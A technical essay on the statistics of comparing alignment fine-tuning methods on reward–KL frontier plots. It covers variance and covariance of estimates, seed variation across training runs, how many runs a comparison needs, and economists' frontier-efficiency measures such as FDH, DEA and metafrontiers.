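A small variation on Re and colleagues' counterexample keeps the reference model, with responses ax, bx and bz. The reward is 1 for a response ending in x and 0 for bz, and β is 0.455. The optimal policy then gives ax, bx and bz probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%.

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Rao–Blackwellized KL | Reward − β × log-ratio | Reward − β × Rao–Blackwellized KL |
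|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 1 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| bx | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| bz | 0 | −1.61 | 0.59 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |

Rao–Blackwellization cuts the standard deviation of the KL from 0.66 to 0.25 but raises that of the gap from zero to 0.35. Knowing K exactly wouldn't help either, because nothing would cancel the reward's noise of 0.30.

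The Rao–Blackwellized estimator is usually best for estimating one model's K, but plain Monte Carlo on the same responses may be much better for measuring a good model's distance from the frontier. The two can also be mixed. Re and colleagues show how to weight two unbiased estimators to minimise the variance of the combined KL estimate, and the same calculation works for R̂ − βK̂. When the model is optimal, this calculation puts all the weight on plain Monte Carlo. Choosing the weight on one part of the sample and applying it to another avoids bias.

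### Where the cancellation stops

Real policies are not optimal. For an arbitrary policy π, the same algebra gives

r(y) − β·ℓ(y) = β·log Z − β·log(π(y)/π_β(y)).

The last term varies from response to response, so some vertical noise remains. It shrinks as the policy approaches π_β, and so does the policy's true shortfall D, which equals β·KL(π‖π_β). For two distributions that are close together, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL, so the standard deviation of the measured gap is roughly

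√(2βD/M).

Suppose β = 0.1, D = 0.05 and we have 512 responses to the prompt. The gap then has a standard deviation of 0.004. If we instead treated the two errors as independent, with a spread per response of 3.6 nats for the log-ratio and the matching 0.36 for reward, we would get 0.023, which is about five times too large. A shortfall of 0.05 would then look barely detectable, although it is more than ten standard deviations from zero. For a policy far from the optimum, the reward and KL errors may be only weakly related or even have opposite signs. If they have opposite signs, treating them as independent understates the noise.

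Z differs between prompts, so each prompt contributes its own constant, β·log Z. On a fixed list of prompts these constants don't change, and the errors still cancel as long as one β is optimal for every prompt. A new list has a different average constant, which moves the point vertically. The frontier for the sampled prompts moves too, so the point stays on that frontier but leaves the one for prompts in general. Comparing a method with a frontier estimated on other prompts therefore adds an error from the difference between the lists. For GRPO, the errors cancel only partly even on a fixed list, because its effective β varies by prompt and no single slope cancels them everywhere.

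R is the gain over the reference model's mean reward, which researchers also estimate from samples, so error in that estimate adds to the error in R. If all the models on the plot share one set of reference responses, this error moves them up or down by the same amount and cancels when we compare methods.

### What to report

Separate error bars for reward and KL leave out the covariance, so a reader can't work out the noise in the gap from them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give large-sample variances for the reward and the KL of their estimated limit, but no covariance between the two. The remedy costs nothing extra to measure. For each prompt i, average the reward gain and the log-ratio over its responses to get R_i and K_i. With P prompts, the estimated covariance matrix of the plotted point has three distinct entries:

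- Var(R̂) = Σ(R_i − R̂)² / [P(P − 1)]
- Var(K̂) = Σ(K_i − K̂)² / [P(P − 1)]
- Cov(R̂, K̂) = Σ(R_i − R̂)(K_i − K̂) / [P(P − 1)]

Statisticians call this clustering by prompt. It correctly treats the prompt as the independent unit, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other, and it includes variation both between prompts and from sampling responses. Re and colleagues do the equivalent for some of their variance ratios with a prompt-cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts along with all their responses.

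With these three numbers, a reader can draw a tilted ellipse around the point instead of a cross, and compute the vertical error for any slope. Publishing R_i and K_i themselves is even better for comparing two models, because others can then take differences prompt by prompt.

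## How much do results change when training is repeated?

Careful evaluation measures K and R for one trained model, but retraining with another seed can change their true values by more than the total evaluation error. In studies that repeated training, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs ranged from 0.3 to 5 percentage points. Many of these figures come from only three runs, so they are rough estimates of the variation.

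Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this problem well before language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) split ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) argued that researchers with only a handful of runs should report intervals instead of single averages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists sensitivity to initialization among the field's weaknesses.

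### Twenty versions of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports an unusually large test of how seeds affect alignment fine-tuning. Li built OXRL, a framework in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for data, training and evaluation. In the main experiment, Li used OXRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 of its variants, running each method with five seeds. Li measured accuracy on the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set, always taking the most likely next token to remove sampling noise from the answers.

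Li compared each variant with plain DPO using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both methods vary equally between runs. Because there were 19 comparisons, Li applied a Bonferroni correction and required a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. These are some of the results:

| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
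| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. These results don't support Li's conclusion that changing the loss function is worth about 1 point. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but with a standard deviation of 2.27, the difference would have to be about 4 points to have that chance of being detected, or 5.5 after the correction. ORPO's lead has an uncorrected 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points, so ORPO may well be several points better than DPO here, but the experiment was too small to tell. SimPO's deficit is large enough to be convincing, at least with the published default settings Li used for each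 method.

These results can't be used to rank the methods on a reward–KL plot, because Li measured accuracy rather than reward and the comparison doesn't include the KL of the finished models. ORPO and SimPO also train without a reference model, so they have no explicit penalty to keep them near one. The results are useful for a frontier comparison only as evidence of how much runs vary.

### Two estimates of the same spread

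Besides the 2.27 in the table, Li gives a standard deviation of 0.61 for DPO on the same model size and benchmark, from a separate set of three runs. The two estimates differ almost fourfold, which looks inconsistent at first.

Part of the gap comes from how the standard deviation is calculated. The three runs scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. Their standard deviation is 0.61 when the divisor is the number of runs, and 0.75 with the usual divisor, which is one less. The 2.27 already seems to use the smaller divisor, since the published p-values are consistent with that.

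Chance could explain the rest of the gap between the two estimates. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ is 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate after three runs and 0.60 to 2.9 times after five. DPO's σ could therefore be from 0.4 to 4.7 points based on the three runs and from 1.4 to 6.5 based on the five, and these ranges overlap a great deal. Two such sets of runs with the same true σ would give estimates at least this far apart about one time in five.

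### Seeds that changed nothing

Li discovered after the main experiments that the seed had no effect in most of them. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training data, uses seed 0 by default, and OXRL never passed it a different one. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at that size, with three working seeds each. All three new DPO runs scored below 50%. SimPO scored 43.4% before the fix and between 36.9% and 41.1% after it. The reported standard deviation of zero had hidden a difference of 2 points for DPO and almost 5 for SimPO.

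The bug also casts some doubt on the 20-way comparison. Twelve of the 20 methods finished with the same training loss on all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same sampler. Yet every method's accuracy varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.60. Identical models that always choose the most likely token should get identical scores, and Li doesn't explain why they didn't. Small numerical differences during evaluation are one possible cause, so some of the spread in that table may not come from training.

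Li claims that the ranking reverses in larger models. At 1.5 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers (SFT) beat all the preference methods and SimPO came last. At 7 billion, SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. Li's compute budget lists two seeds per method at this size, but the reruns with working seeds covered only the 1.5- and 3-billion models. The 7-billion results therefore appear to come from one distinct run per method.

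If σ is 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is then very weak evidence that it is better, while its 9.4-point lead over SFT would be hard to explain by seed variation alone. But more seeds wouldn't have revealed that both leads depend on the scoring rule. The headline scores count only answers in the required format. When Li used a more lenient rule to extract the answers, DPO led with 85.0%, and SimPO was only 0.7 points ahead of SFT.

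### Measurements from other tasks

Other recent studies report widely varying values of σ. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.32 points across three runs of DAPO, a relative of GRPO. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 across three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, and *DAGent* (2026) reports values below 1.6 for its own method.

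In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The 7.7-point range between runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs.

Two good runs and one bad one look more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and the reported standard deviation will then be small. The small values above therefore don't rule out occasional failures.

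The variation also depends on the measure. In the Greek experiment, the typical length of the reasoning varied little between seeds (132 to 152 words). *CaveBench* (2026) tested models on sequences of physical events. Two runs of KTO, a preference method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, scored 35.0% and 41.5% on sequences of four events but the same on sequences of six. A low σ for one measure is therefore weak evidence of a low σ for another, and the same caution should apply to K and R.

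Training methods also differ in how much their results vary between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures on three models with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of its agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and procedures with DPO were generally less sensitive to the seed. This may be because GRPO samples new responses during training, which adds a source of randomness that DPO lacks.

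Repeating training can change results more or less than repeating evaluation does. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted vision-language models by training a few input vectors. Re-evaluating a fixed model moved its score by at most 0.51 points, while the standard deviation between training runs was 12–43% of the mean. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), repeated evaluation on 30 competition maths problems gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 across three training runs. Some papers measure only one of these sources of variation. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), DPO's intervals come from five seeds that resample answers from a finished model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

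A single training run can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant across the evaluation items (p ≤ 0.02). A researcher with only one run would have reported, with some confidence, an effect whose sign depended on the seed. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test item, is the right unit for comparing training objectives.

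### How many runs does a comparison need?

If two methods have the same σ, the number of runs needed for each is

n = 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_power)² / Δ².

Here Δ is the difference we want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α/2 is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_power is 0.84. To detect a difference of 1 point, this gives n = 15.7σ²:

| σ (points) | Runs per method |
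|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 4.4 | 304 |

The formula assumes σ is known, so when it gives a small number of runs, adding one or two more is safer. If the methods have different spreads, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ².

Uncertainty about σ matters much more, and it makes three pilot runs nearly useless for planning an experiment. DPO's three working runs are consistent with a σ anywhere from 0.4 to 4.7 points, so detecting a 1-point difference could take anywhere from 3 to about 345 runs.

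Pooling several settings gives a more precise estimate of σ if σ is similar across them. With three seeds at each of ten values of β, the 95% interval for σ narrows to 0.77–1.44 times the estimate. A frontier plot needs a sweep over β anyway, so this is a sensible way to use the runs.

Training a small model 63 times at one setting is cheap. By Li's figures, one DPO run on a single H100 processor takes about 20 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters and six hours at 7 billion, so 63 runs would take 21 processor-hours at the smaller size and 378 at the larger. At the $3 an hour that Li assumes, that is about $63 and $1,130. Cost is therefore a weak reason to rely on single runs at the smaller size, although a full frontier multiplies these figures by the number of settings.

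Using the same seed numbers for both methods doesn't necessarily reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* paired its method with DAPO by seed and found an average gain of 3.15 points. The standard deviation of the gains was 0.61, compared with about 0.47 expected from independent runs with the same individual spreads. Three pairs are too few to establish that pairing did harm, but there's no sign that it helped. Pairing makes more sense when two runs share an actual starting point, not just a seed number. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the gain from DPO over the supervised model with the same seed averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 over five seeds.

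### Another run or more prompts?

Suppose we train n runs of one setting and evaluate them all on the same P prompts, with M responses to each. The average score then has a variance of

T/n + B/P + I/(nP) + W/(nPM).

- **T** is the variance of the true mean score between runs.
- **B** is the variance between prompts that all runs share, because some prompts are harder for every run.
- **I** is the variance from prompts that one run happens to handle better than another.
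- **W** is the variance between responses to the same prompt.

We can't separate B from I with a single run, and the previous section's formula for one model combined them. Adding prompts reduces every term except T/n, adding runs reduces every term except B/P, and adding responses reduces only the last term.

The spread between runs that papers report includes I/P and W/(PM) as well as T. If two runs of one setting disagreed on a fifth of the GSM8K problems, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.87 points even if both had the same true accuracy. The standard deviation across DPO's three working seeds is smaller, at 0.75 points, so those runs are compatible with no true difference between the models.

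If the true accuracies do vary, with a standard deviation of 2 points, one run on 1,319 problems has a standard error of 2.18 points. This leaves out B, which largely cancels when two methods are tested on the same prompts. Doubling the number of problems reduces the standard error only to 2.09, but adding a second run reduces it to 1.54.

The best split of a budget also depends on costs. If training one run costs c_run and evaluating it on one prompt costs c_prompt, the variance that more runs can reduce is lowest for a given budget at

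P = √[(I + W/M)/T × c_run/c_prompt].

At this point, evaluation's share of the budget equals its share of that variance. Li's evaluations took about 15 minutes each on average, while training DPO took 20 minutes. With the numbers above, the best choice would be about 650 problems per run, or half of GSM8K's test set, and the time saved could be used for more runs. If the true standard deviation were only 0.5 points, the best choice would be about 2,600 problems, more than the test set contains.

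The true advantage of one method over another varies from prompt to prompt, and additional training runs don't average out that variation. A claim about prompts in general therefore needs a large number of prompts, P, no matter how many runs there are.

### Seeds move KL as well as reward

Retraining changes both the KL divergence (K) and the reward (R), as it did in the five repeated runs of Amini and colleagues. Separate error bars for K and R don't show how the two changes are related, which can matter a great deal.

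Suppose that across seeds, KL has a standard deviation of 2 nats and reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the frontier rises by 0.1 per nat. The standard deviation of the runs' height above the frontier then depends on the correlation between KL and reward. It is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, because the runs lie on a line parallel to the frontier. It is 0.28 if they are uncorrelated and 0.40 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

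The formula for π_β determines how sampling errors in reward and KL are related at the optimum, but no such rule covers variation between training runs. A run that learns faster may reach a point further along the same frontier, while an unstable run may increase KL without increasing reward.

Published numbers are not enough to answer this question. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced a method that trains on differences in reward, reports standard deviations for reward and KL on a summarization task, but not the correlation between them. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, PPO reached a reward of 1.74 ± 0.04 at 29.3 ± 0.61 nats, and REBEL reached 1.84 ± 0.04 at 32.6 ± 0.59. REBEL's reward was 0.10 higher, but its KL was also 3.3 nats higher. If PPO's frontier rises by more than 0.03 per nat in that region, PPO would match REBEL's reward at equal KL.

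The table describes its error bars as standard deviations over three seeds, but they are oddly similar. For all eight combinations of method and model size at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the error bar for KL is between 1.8% and 2.1% of the KL. Standard deviations estimated from three training runs should vary far more than that. Even if every method had the same relative spread, the chance of agreement this close would be roughly one in a million. The error bars look more like evaluation noise from a fixed number of prompts. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports a larger spread for DPO, with a KL of 37.3 ± 2.0 nats over three seeds. The paper's reward–KL curve groups test scores by KL, so it shows how reward and KL vary across test examples, not across runs.

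*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a better approach. It draws a reward–KL curve from the checkpoints of each of three runs, uses linear interpolation to estimate each run's reward at the same fixed KL values, and bootstraps an interval at each value. This expresses the joint variation in reward and KL as differences in reward at a given KL, which is what a frontier comparison needs. The intervals are still very rough because three runs allow only ten distinct bootstrap resamples.

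*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead smooths across runs with different KL penalties and attributes most of the remaining differences between its method and PPO to noise. That seems fair, but a smoothed curve doesn't show how much results vary between runs at the same setting.

The simplest improvement would be to publish K and R as a pair for every run. A few pairs at one setting give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If five runs show no correlation, the 95% interval still extends from −0.88 to 0.88. But researchers can pool pairs from a whole sweep over β, as with the estimates of σ, by measuring each run's deviation from its own setting's average.

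## How do economists score distance from a frontier?

Economists have measured how far firms fall short of a production frontier since 1957, and most of their definitions carry over to reward–KL plots. A firm turns inputs such as labour and fuel into outputs such as grain. For a policy, KL divergence is the input and reward is the output. A point's *inefficiency score* is its distance from the frontier in a stated direction, so a score of zero means the point is on the frontier. For now, we treat every plotted position as exact, which makes the scores easier to define.

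### From farms to policies

Michael Farrell, a Cambridge economist, started this line of work. Most earlier econometric studies described the average performance of firms. Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003), in *The Tale of Two Research Communities*, explain that Farrell allowed for firms that waste inputs and compared each firm with the best practice observed. He fitted a surface of flat pieces tightly over the data and applied the method to American agriculture, state by state, with one output and four inputs. A. J. Hoffman, a discussant of Farrell's paper, pointed out that the new algorithm for linear programming could compute the scores. In 1978 Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes generalized the method to several outputs, and it became known as data envelopment analysis (DEA).

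On a reward–KL plot, KL divergence (K) is the only input and reward (R) is the only output. This is the simplest case of a theory built for many inputs and outputs. The analogy is looser for the input, because KL divergence isn't a resource that anyone buys. But it brings risks of lost abilities and exploited reward-model errors, which are reason enough to treat it as an input to keep low.

### What can a policy reach?

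The *attainable set* contains every combination of input and output that is feasible. For policies, a convenient definition is

Ψ = {(K, R) : some policy has a KL of at most K and a reward gain of at least R}.

The frontier is the upper edge of the production set, which contains every feasible combination of inputs and outputs. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, list the minimal conditions economists usually impose on such a set, apart from a technical one about its boundary. One is that a firm with no inputs has no output. Policies satisfy this exactly, because only the reference model has a KL of zero, and its reward gain is zero by definition.

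Another condition is *free disposability*, the ability to waste inputs and outputs. If a firm can produce 10 tonnes of grain with 5 workers, it can also produce 9 tonnes with 6. Policies can't always do this; for instance, none has zero KL and a reward below the reference model's, because lowering the reward requires some divergence. Ψ still satisfies the condition because its definition uses "at most" and "at least". A policy that stays within a budget of 5 nats also stays within one of 6, so the frontier never falls as K grows. This suits a developer with a KL budget, who can leave part of it unused.

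Many economists add a stronger condition, *convexity*, which means that every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. Simar and Wilson regard this as an empirical question and cite several studies in which the data did not support it. However, we can prove convexity for the set of all policies.

Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and flip a biased coin before each response, using π₁ with probability α and π₂ otherwise. The result is itself a policy, π_mix = απ₁ + (1−α)π₂. Its mean reward gain is the weighted average, αR₁ + (1−α)R₂. Its KL is

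αK₁ + (1−α)K₂ − [α·KL(π₁‖π_mix) + (1−α)·KL(π₂‖π_mix)].

The bracket can't be negative, so the mixture's KL is at most the weighted average of the two. The mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two points or to the left of it, so the set is convex. The bracket's size depends on how easily one can tell from a response which policy generated it. With a fair coin, it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

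The policies that a network of fixed size can represent need not form a convex set. Averaging the weights of two networks gives a third network whose probabilities are generally not the average of theirs. To use a mixture of the two policies, a developer would have to keep both models and choose between them at random.

A developer may also have good reason to reject an available mixture. Suppose two thirds of responses come from the reference model and the rest from a 9-nat model. The mixture's KL is at most 3 nats, but a third of its responses come from a model far from the reference. If the developer limits KL because such models exploit the reward model's errors, a single 3-nat model may well be safer than the mixture.

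### A staircase or a hull

Economists don't observe the attainable set directly, so they estimate it from the firms in their sample. The two standard estimates differ only in whether they assume the set is convex.

The *free disposal hull*, or FDH, which Deprins and colleagues proposed in 1984, assumes only free disposability. With one input and one output, its frontier is the highest reward among the observed points that don't exceed a given KL:

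F_FDH(K) = max{R_i : K_i ≤ K}.

Its graph is a staircase that steps up at each undominated point. DEA also allows weighted averages of the points:

F_DEA(K) = max{Σ w_i·R_i : Σ w_i·K_i ≤ K, w_i ≥ 0, Σ w_i = 1}.

This gives the lowest concave, non-decreasing curve with no observed point above it. FDH is the same problem with each weight restricted to 0 or 1 (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2022, *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*).

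Consider two methods with three trained models each, plus the reference model at (0, 0):

- **Method A:** (2, 1.0), (4, 1.6) and (8, 2.0)
- **Method B:** (3, 0.9), (5, 1.65) and (9, 1.9)

Pooling all seven points gives one frontier for both methods. All of A's points lie on it, whichever estimate we use. The vertical gaps for B's points are as follows:

| B's model | Reward | FDH frontier | FDH gap | DEA frontier | DEA gap |
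|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| K = 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| K = 9 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

The estimates disagree most at K = 3. FDH compares B's model with A's 2-nat model, whose reward is 0.1 higher. DEA compares it with an equal mixture of A's 2-nat and 4-nat models, whose reward of 1.3 is 0.4 higher. By the argument above, that mixture is a real policy with a KL between 2.31 and 3 nats. A developer could therefore gain the 0.4 by flipping a coin between the two models, if a mixture is acceptable. The FDH gap is relevant to a developer who will deploy only one of the trained models.

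At K = 5, B has a model on the frontier under FDH but not under DEA. FDH includes B's model because no single observed model dominates it. DEA also compares it with mixtures of models, and it falls 0.05 below a mixture of A's 4-nat and 8-nat models.

A third option is to join neighbouring points, as readers often do by eye. Simar and Wilson describe a formal version by Jeong and Simar, the *linearized* FDH, which connects the corners of the staircase. In this example its gaps are 0.4, 0 and 0.1. If the lines represent mixtures, there is no reason to mix only neighbours, and allowing all mixtures leads to DEA. If they represent a guess about the models that intermediate values of β would have produced, DEA doesn't follow, but the guess needs its own evidence.

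With exact measurements, neither estimate can overstate the limit for all policies. Both usually understate it, especially near the reference model. The derivatives given earlier for the optimal policy imply that, for small K,

R ≈ √(2VK),

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model (averaged over prompts). The true limit therefore starts out vertical and bends over. If this formula held up to 2 nats and the limit passed through A's first point, the best reward at 0.5 nats would be 0.5. DEA would put it at 0.25, and FDH at zero.

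The same formula shows why another common assumption, *constant returns to scale*, fails. It means that doubling all inputs can double all outputs, which would turn the frontier into a straight ray from the origin through the point with the most reward per nat. In the example, that point is A's 2-nat model, at 0.5 per nat, so the ray would reach a reward of 4.0 at 8 nats. A's 8-nat model would then score as only half efficient, even though it has the highest reward of all. This mistake is easy to make because constant returns are the default in deaR, the software package by Bolós and colleagues. The formulas above correspond to its "variable returns" option.

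### Why ratios of reward fail

Farrell measured efficiency with ratios, and the standard output score is still a ratio, the frontier's output divided by the firm's. A firm with a score of 1.25 could produce 25% more from the same inputs. A ratio works for tonnes of grain because zero tonnes means no grain.

A reward of zero has no such meaning. If a reward model learned from comparisons, adding 10 to every score would change none of its predictions. But it would change every ratio. Suppose the reference model's mean raw reward is −1.5. These are the DEA output scores for method B, first from reward gains and then from raw rewards:

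| B's model | Score from gains | Score from raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| K = 5 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| K = 9 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

With raw rewards, the 5-nat model ranks below the 9-nat model instead of above it. The 3-nat model's raw reward is −0.6, and its score of 0.33 would normally mean that it lies beyond the frontier.

Making every number positive first doesn't solve the problem. *Negative data in DEA* describes adding a large constant as the traditional remedy but warns that this may change the results, including the order of the firms. Bolós and colleagues recommend shifting negative data but say it isn't always appropriate.

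Ratios of reward *gains* are more defensible, since subtracting the reference model's mean removes the arbitrary constant. B's 3-nat model gains 0.9 out of an attainable 1.3, or 69%. But this percentage is unstable when gains are small. A model that gains 0.15 out of an attainable 0.20 scores 75%, and an error of 0.1 in the reference model's mean reward would change that to 50% or 83%, while the difference between the two gains would still be 0.05. The percentage is negative for a model whose reward has fallen.

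### Directional distance

The *directional distance* uses subtraction instead. It asks how far a point can move in a chosen direction before it leaves the attainable set:

δ(K, R) = max{δ : (K − δ·d_K, R + δ·d_R) is in Ψ}.

d_K and d_R set the direction, and both must be zero or positive. With d_K = 0 and d_R = 1, δ is the vertical gap F(K) − R. With d_K = 1 and d_R = 0, δ is the number of nats by which a policy could reduce its KL without losing reward. Simar and Wilson (2013), in *Statistical Approaches for Nonparametric Frontier Models*, note that a measure of this kind allows negative values, such as an investment fund's negative return. Reward can also be negative.

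*The directional distance function and the translation invariance property* (Aparicio, Pastor and Vidal Giménez, 2016) shows that for some directions, the score still depends on the zero point, so shifting the data can change it. The most obvious case is setting d_R to the firm's own output. The directional distance then equals the ratio score minus 1 and has all the same faults. Using the same fixed direction for every model avoids this.

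The choice of direction can also change which model looks worst. Here are DEA scores for B's models in three directions:

| B's model | Vertical (reward) | Horizontal (nats) | Range direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| K = 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| K = 9 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The 3-nat model is the worst vertically, and the 9-nat model is the worst horizontally because the frontier is nearly flat at high K, where a small loss of reward corresponds to a lot of unnecessary divergence. The third column uses a direction that Bolós and colleagues include in their software for negative data. It points from each model towards an ideal with the lowest KL and the highest reward in the sample, (0, 2.0) here, and it makes the two models tie. Its scores have no units, but they depend on the sample's extremes, so one new run with a very high reward would change the direction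 for every other model, even if nobody would deploy that run.

For comparing alignment methods, the vertical direction is usually the best choice because it measures how much more reward was available at the same KL, which is what matters under a KL budget. It is also less sensitive to reward errors where the curve is flat. If the slope is 0.1 per nat, an error of 0.05 in reward changes the horizontal score by 0.5 nats. Near the reference model, however, the curve is steep, so a small error in K has a large effect on the vertical gap.

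Like β, vertical gaps depend on the scale of the reward, so they aren't comparable between reward models. Setting d_R to the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model would express each gap in standard deviations, which at least makes the scale explicit.

### When the price of KL is known

Farrell also separated two kinds of inefficiency. Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, describe *technical* efficiency as not wasting resources and *allocative* efficiency as not misallocating them, given their prices. A farm may waste nothing and still use too much fuel when fuel is expensive.

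The coefficient β is the price here. Each model is worth R − βK, and its total shortfall is the difference from the best available value. With β = 0.2, the best model is A's at 4 nats, with a value of 0.8. B's shortfalls split into a technical part (the vertical gap) and an allocative part (the cost of being at the wrong K):

| B's model | Total shortfall | FDH: technical + allocative | DEA: technical + allocative |
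|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 + 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.10 |
| K = 5 | 0.15 | 0 + 0.15 | 0.05 + 0.10 |
| K = 9 | 0.70 | 0.10 + 0.60 | 0.10 + 0.60 |

The totals are the same for both estimates because, for a fixed β, a weighted average of models is never worth more than the best of them. In *Top Down Axiomatic Modeling of Metatechnologies and Evaluating Directional Economic Efficiency*, Mehdiloo, Sadeghi and Kerstens (2024) prove more generally that the greatest attainable profit doesn't depend on whether mixtures within a group are allowed, though the split between technical and allocative parts does. A developer who can commit to one β therefore doesn't need to choose between FDH and DEA. Justifying that β is difficult, and the choice affects which model is best. B's best model is the one at 5 nats when β is 0.2 per nat, but the one at 9 nats when β is 0.05.

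### Metafrontiers

A gap between a B model and the pooled frontier could mean that B is a weaker method or that the model was poorly trained. Economists face the same problem when firms work under different conditions. Battese, Rao and O'Donnell (2004), in *A Metafrontier Production Function for Estimation of Technical Efficiencies and Technology Gaps*, studied garment firms in five regions of Indonesia, allowing each region its own frontier. They compared the regions using a *metafrontier*, a frontier for the whole industry.

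O'Donnell, Rao and Battese (2008) set out the general framework in *Metafrontier frameworks for the study of firm-level efficiencies and technology ratios*. They warn against comparing scores measured from different frontiers, such as a Canadian university's distance from the Canadian frontier and an Australian university's distance from the Australian one. In the example, such a comparison would hide the fact that B's frontier is lower, because A's 4-nat model and B's 5-nat model are each on their own method's frontier and both score zero.

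O'Donnell and colleagues split efficiency into a product. If a firm produces 60% of what the metafrontier allows and 80% of what its own group's frontier allows, the group's frontier is at 75% of the metafrontier, because 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.75. For reward we need a sum instead:

gap to the pooled frontier = gap to the method's own frontier + gap between the two frontiers.

B's own DEA frontier starts at the reference model and runs straight to the 5-nat model, passing above the 3-nat one. At K = 3 its height is 0.99, which B could reach by using the 5-nat model for 60% of responses and the reference model for the other 40%. The full split is:

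| B's model | Gap to pooled frontier | Gap to B's own frontier | Gap between frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| K = 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| K = 9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

At K = 3, 0.40 = 0.09 + 0.31, so most of the gap comes from the difference between the methods' frontiers. In agriculture, O'Donnell and colleagues connect the first part with management and training and the second with the firm's surroundings, such as roads and ports. In alignment, a developer can reduce the first part by tuning B better and the second by switching to A. Switching methods is much easier for a developer than moving to another country is for a farmer, so the second part is more useful in practice here than it often is in economics.

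The split depends on which models are in the sample. If we left out the reference model, B's own frontier would begin at its 3-nat model, and the same gap of 0.40 would become 0 + 0.40. The reference model belongs in every method's sample, since any developer can choose not to train. The zeros in the table are also weak evidence of good tuning. With only three models, at least one must lie on the method's own frontier, and more runs could raise that frontier but not lower it. A method with few runs will therefore tend to look well tuned but weak.

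### Should one hull cover both methods?

O'Donnell and colleagues define the metafrontier as the boundary of everything that at least one group can do. The combined set need not be convex even if each group's set is, but they use DEA to draw one convex hull around all the data. Mehdiloo and colleagues call this a basic error that is still widespread in applied work. They distinguish *within-group* convexity, which allows mixtures of firms in the same group, from *between-group* convexity, which allows mixtures across groups. Using a single hull means assuming both, and between-group convexity is often implausible for firms. For example, the average of a rice farm in one climate and a wheat farm in another may not be possible anywhere.

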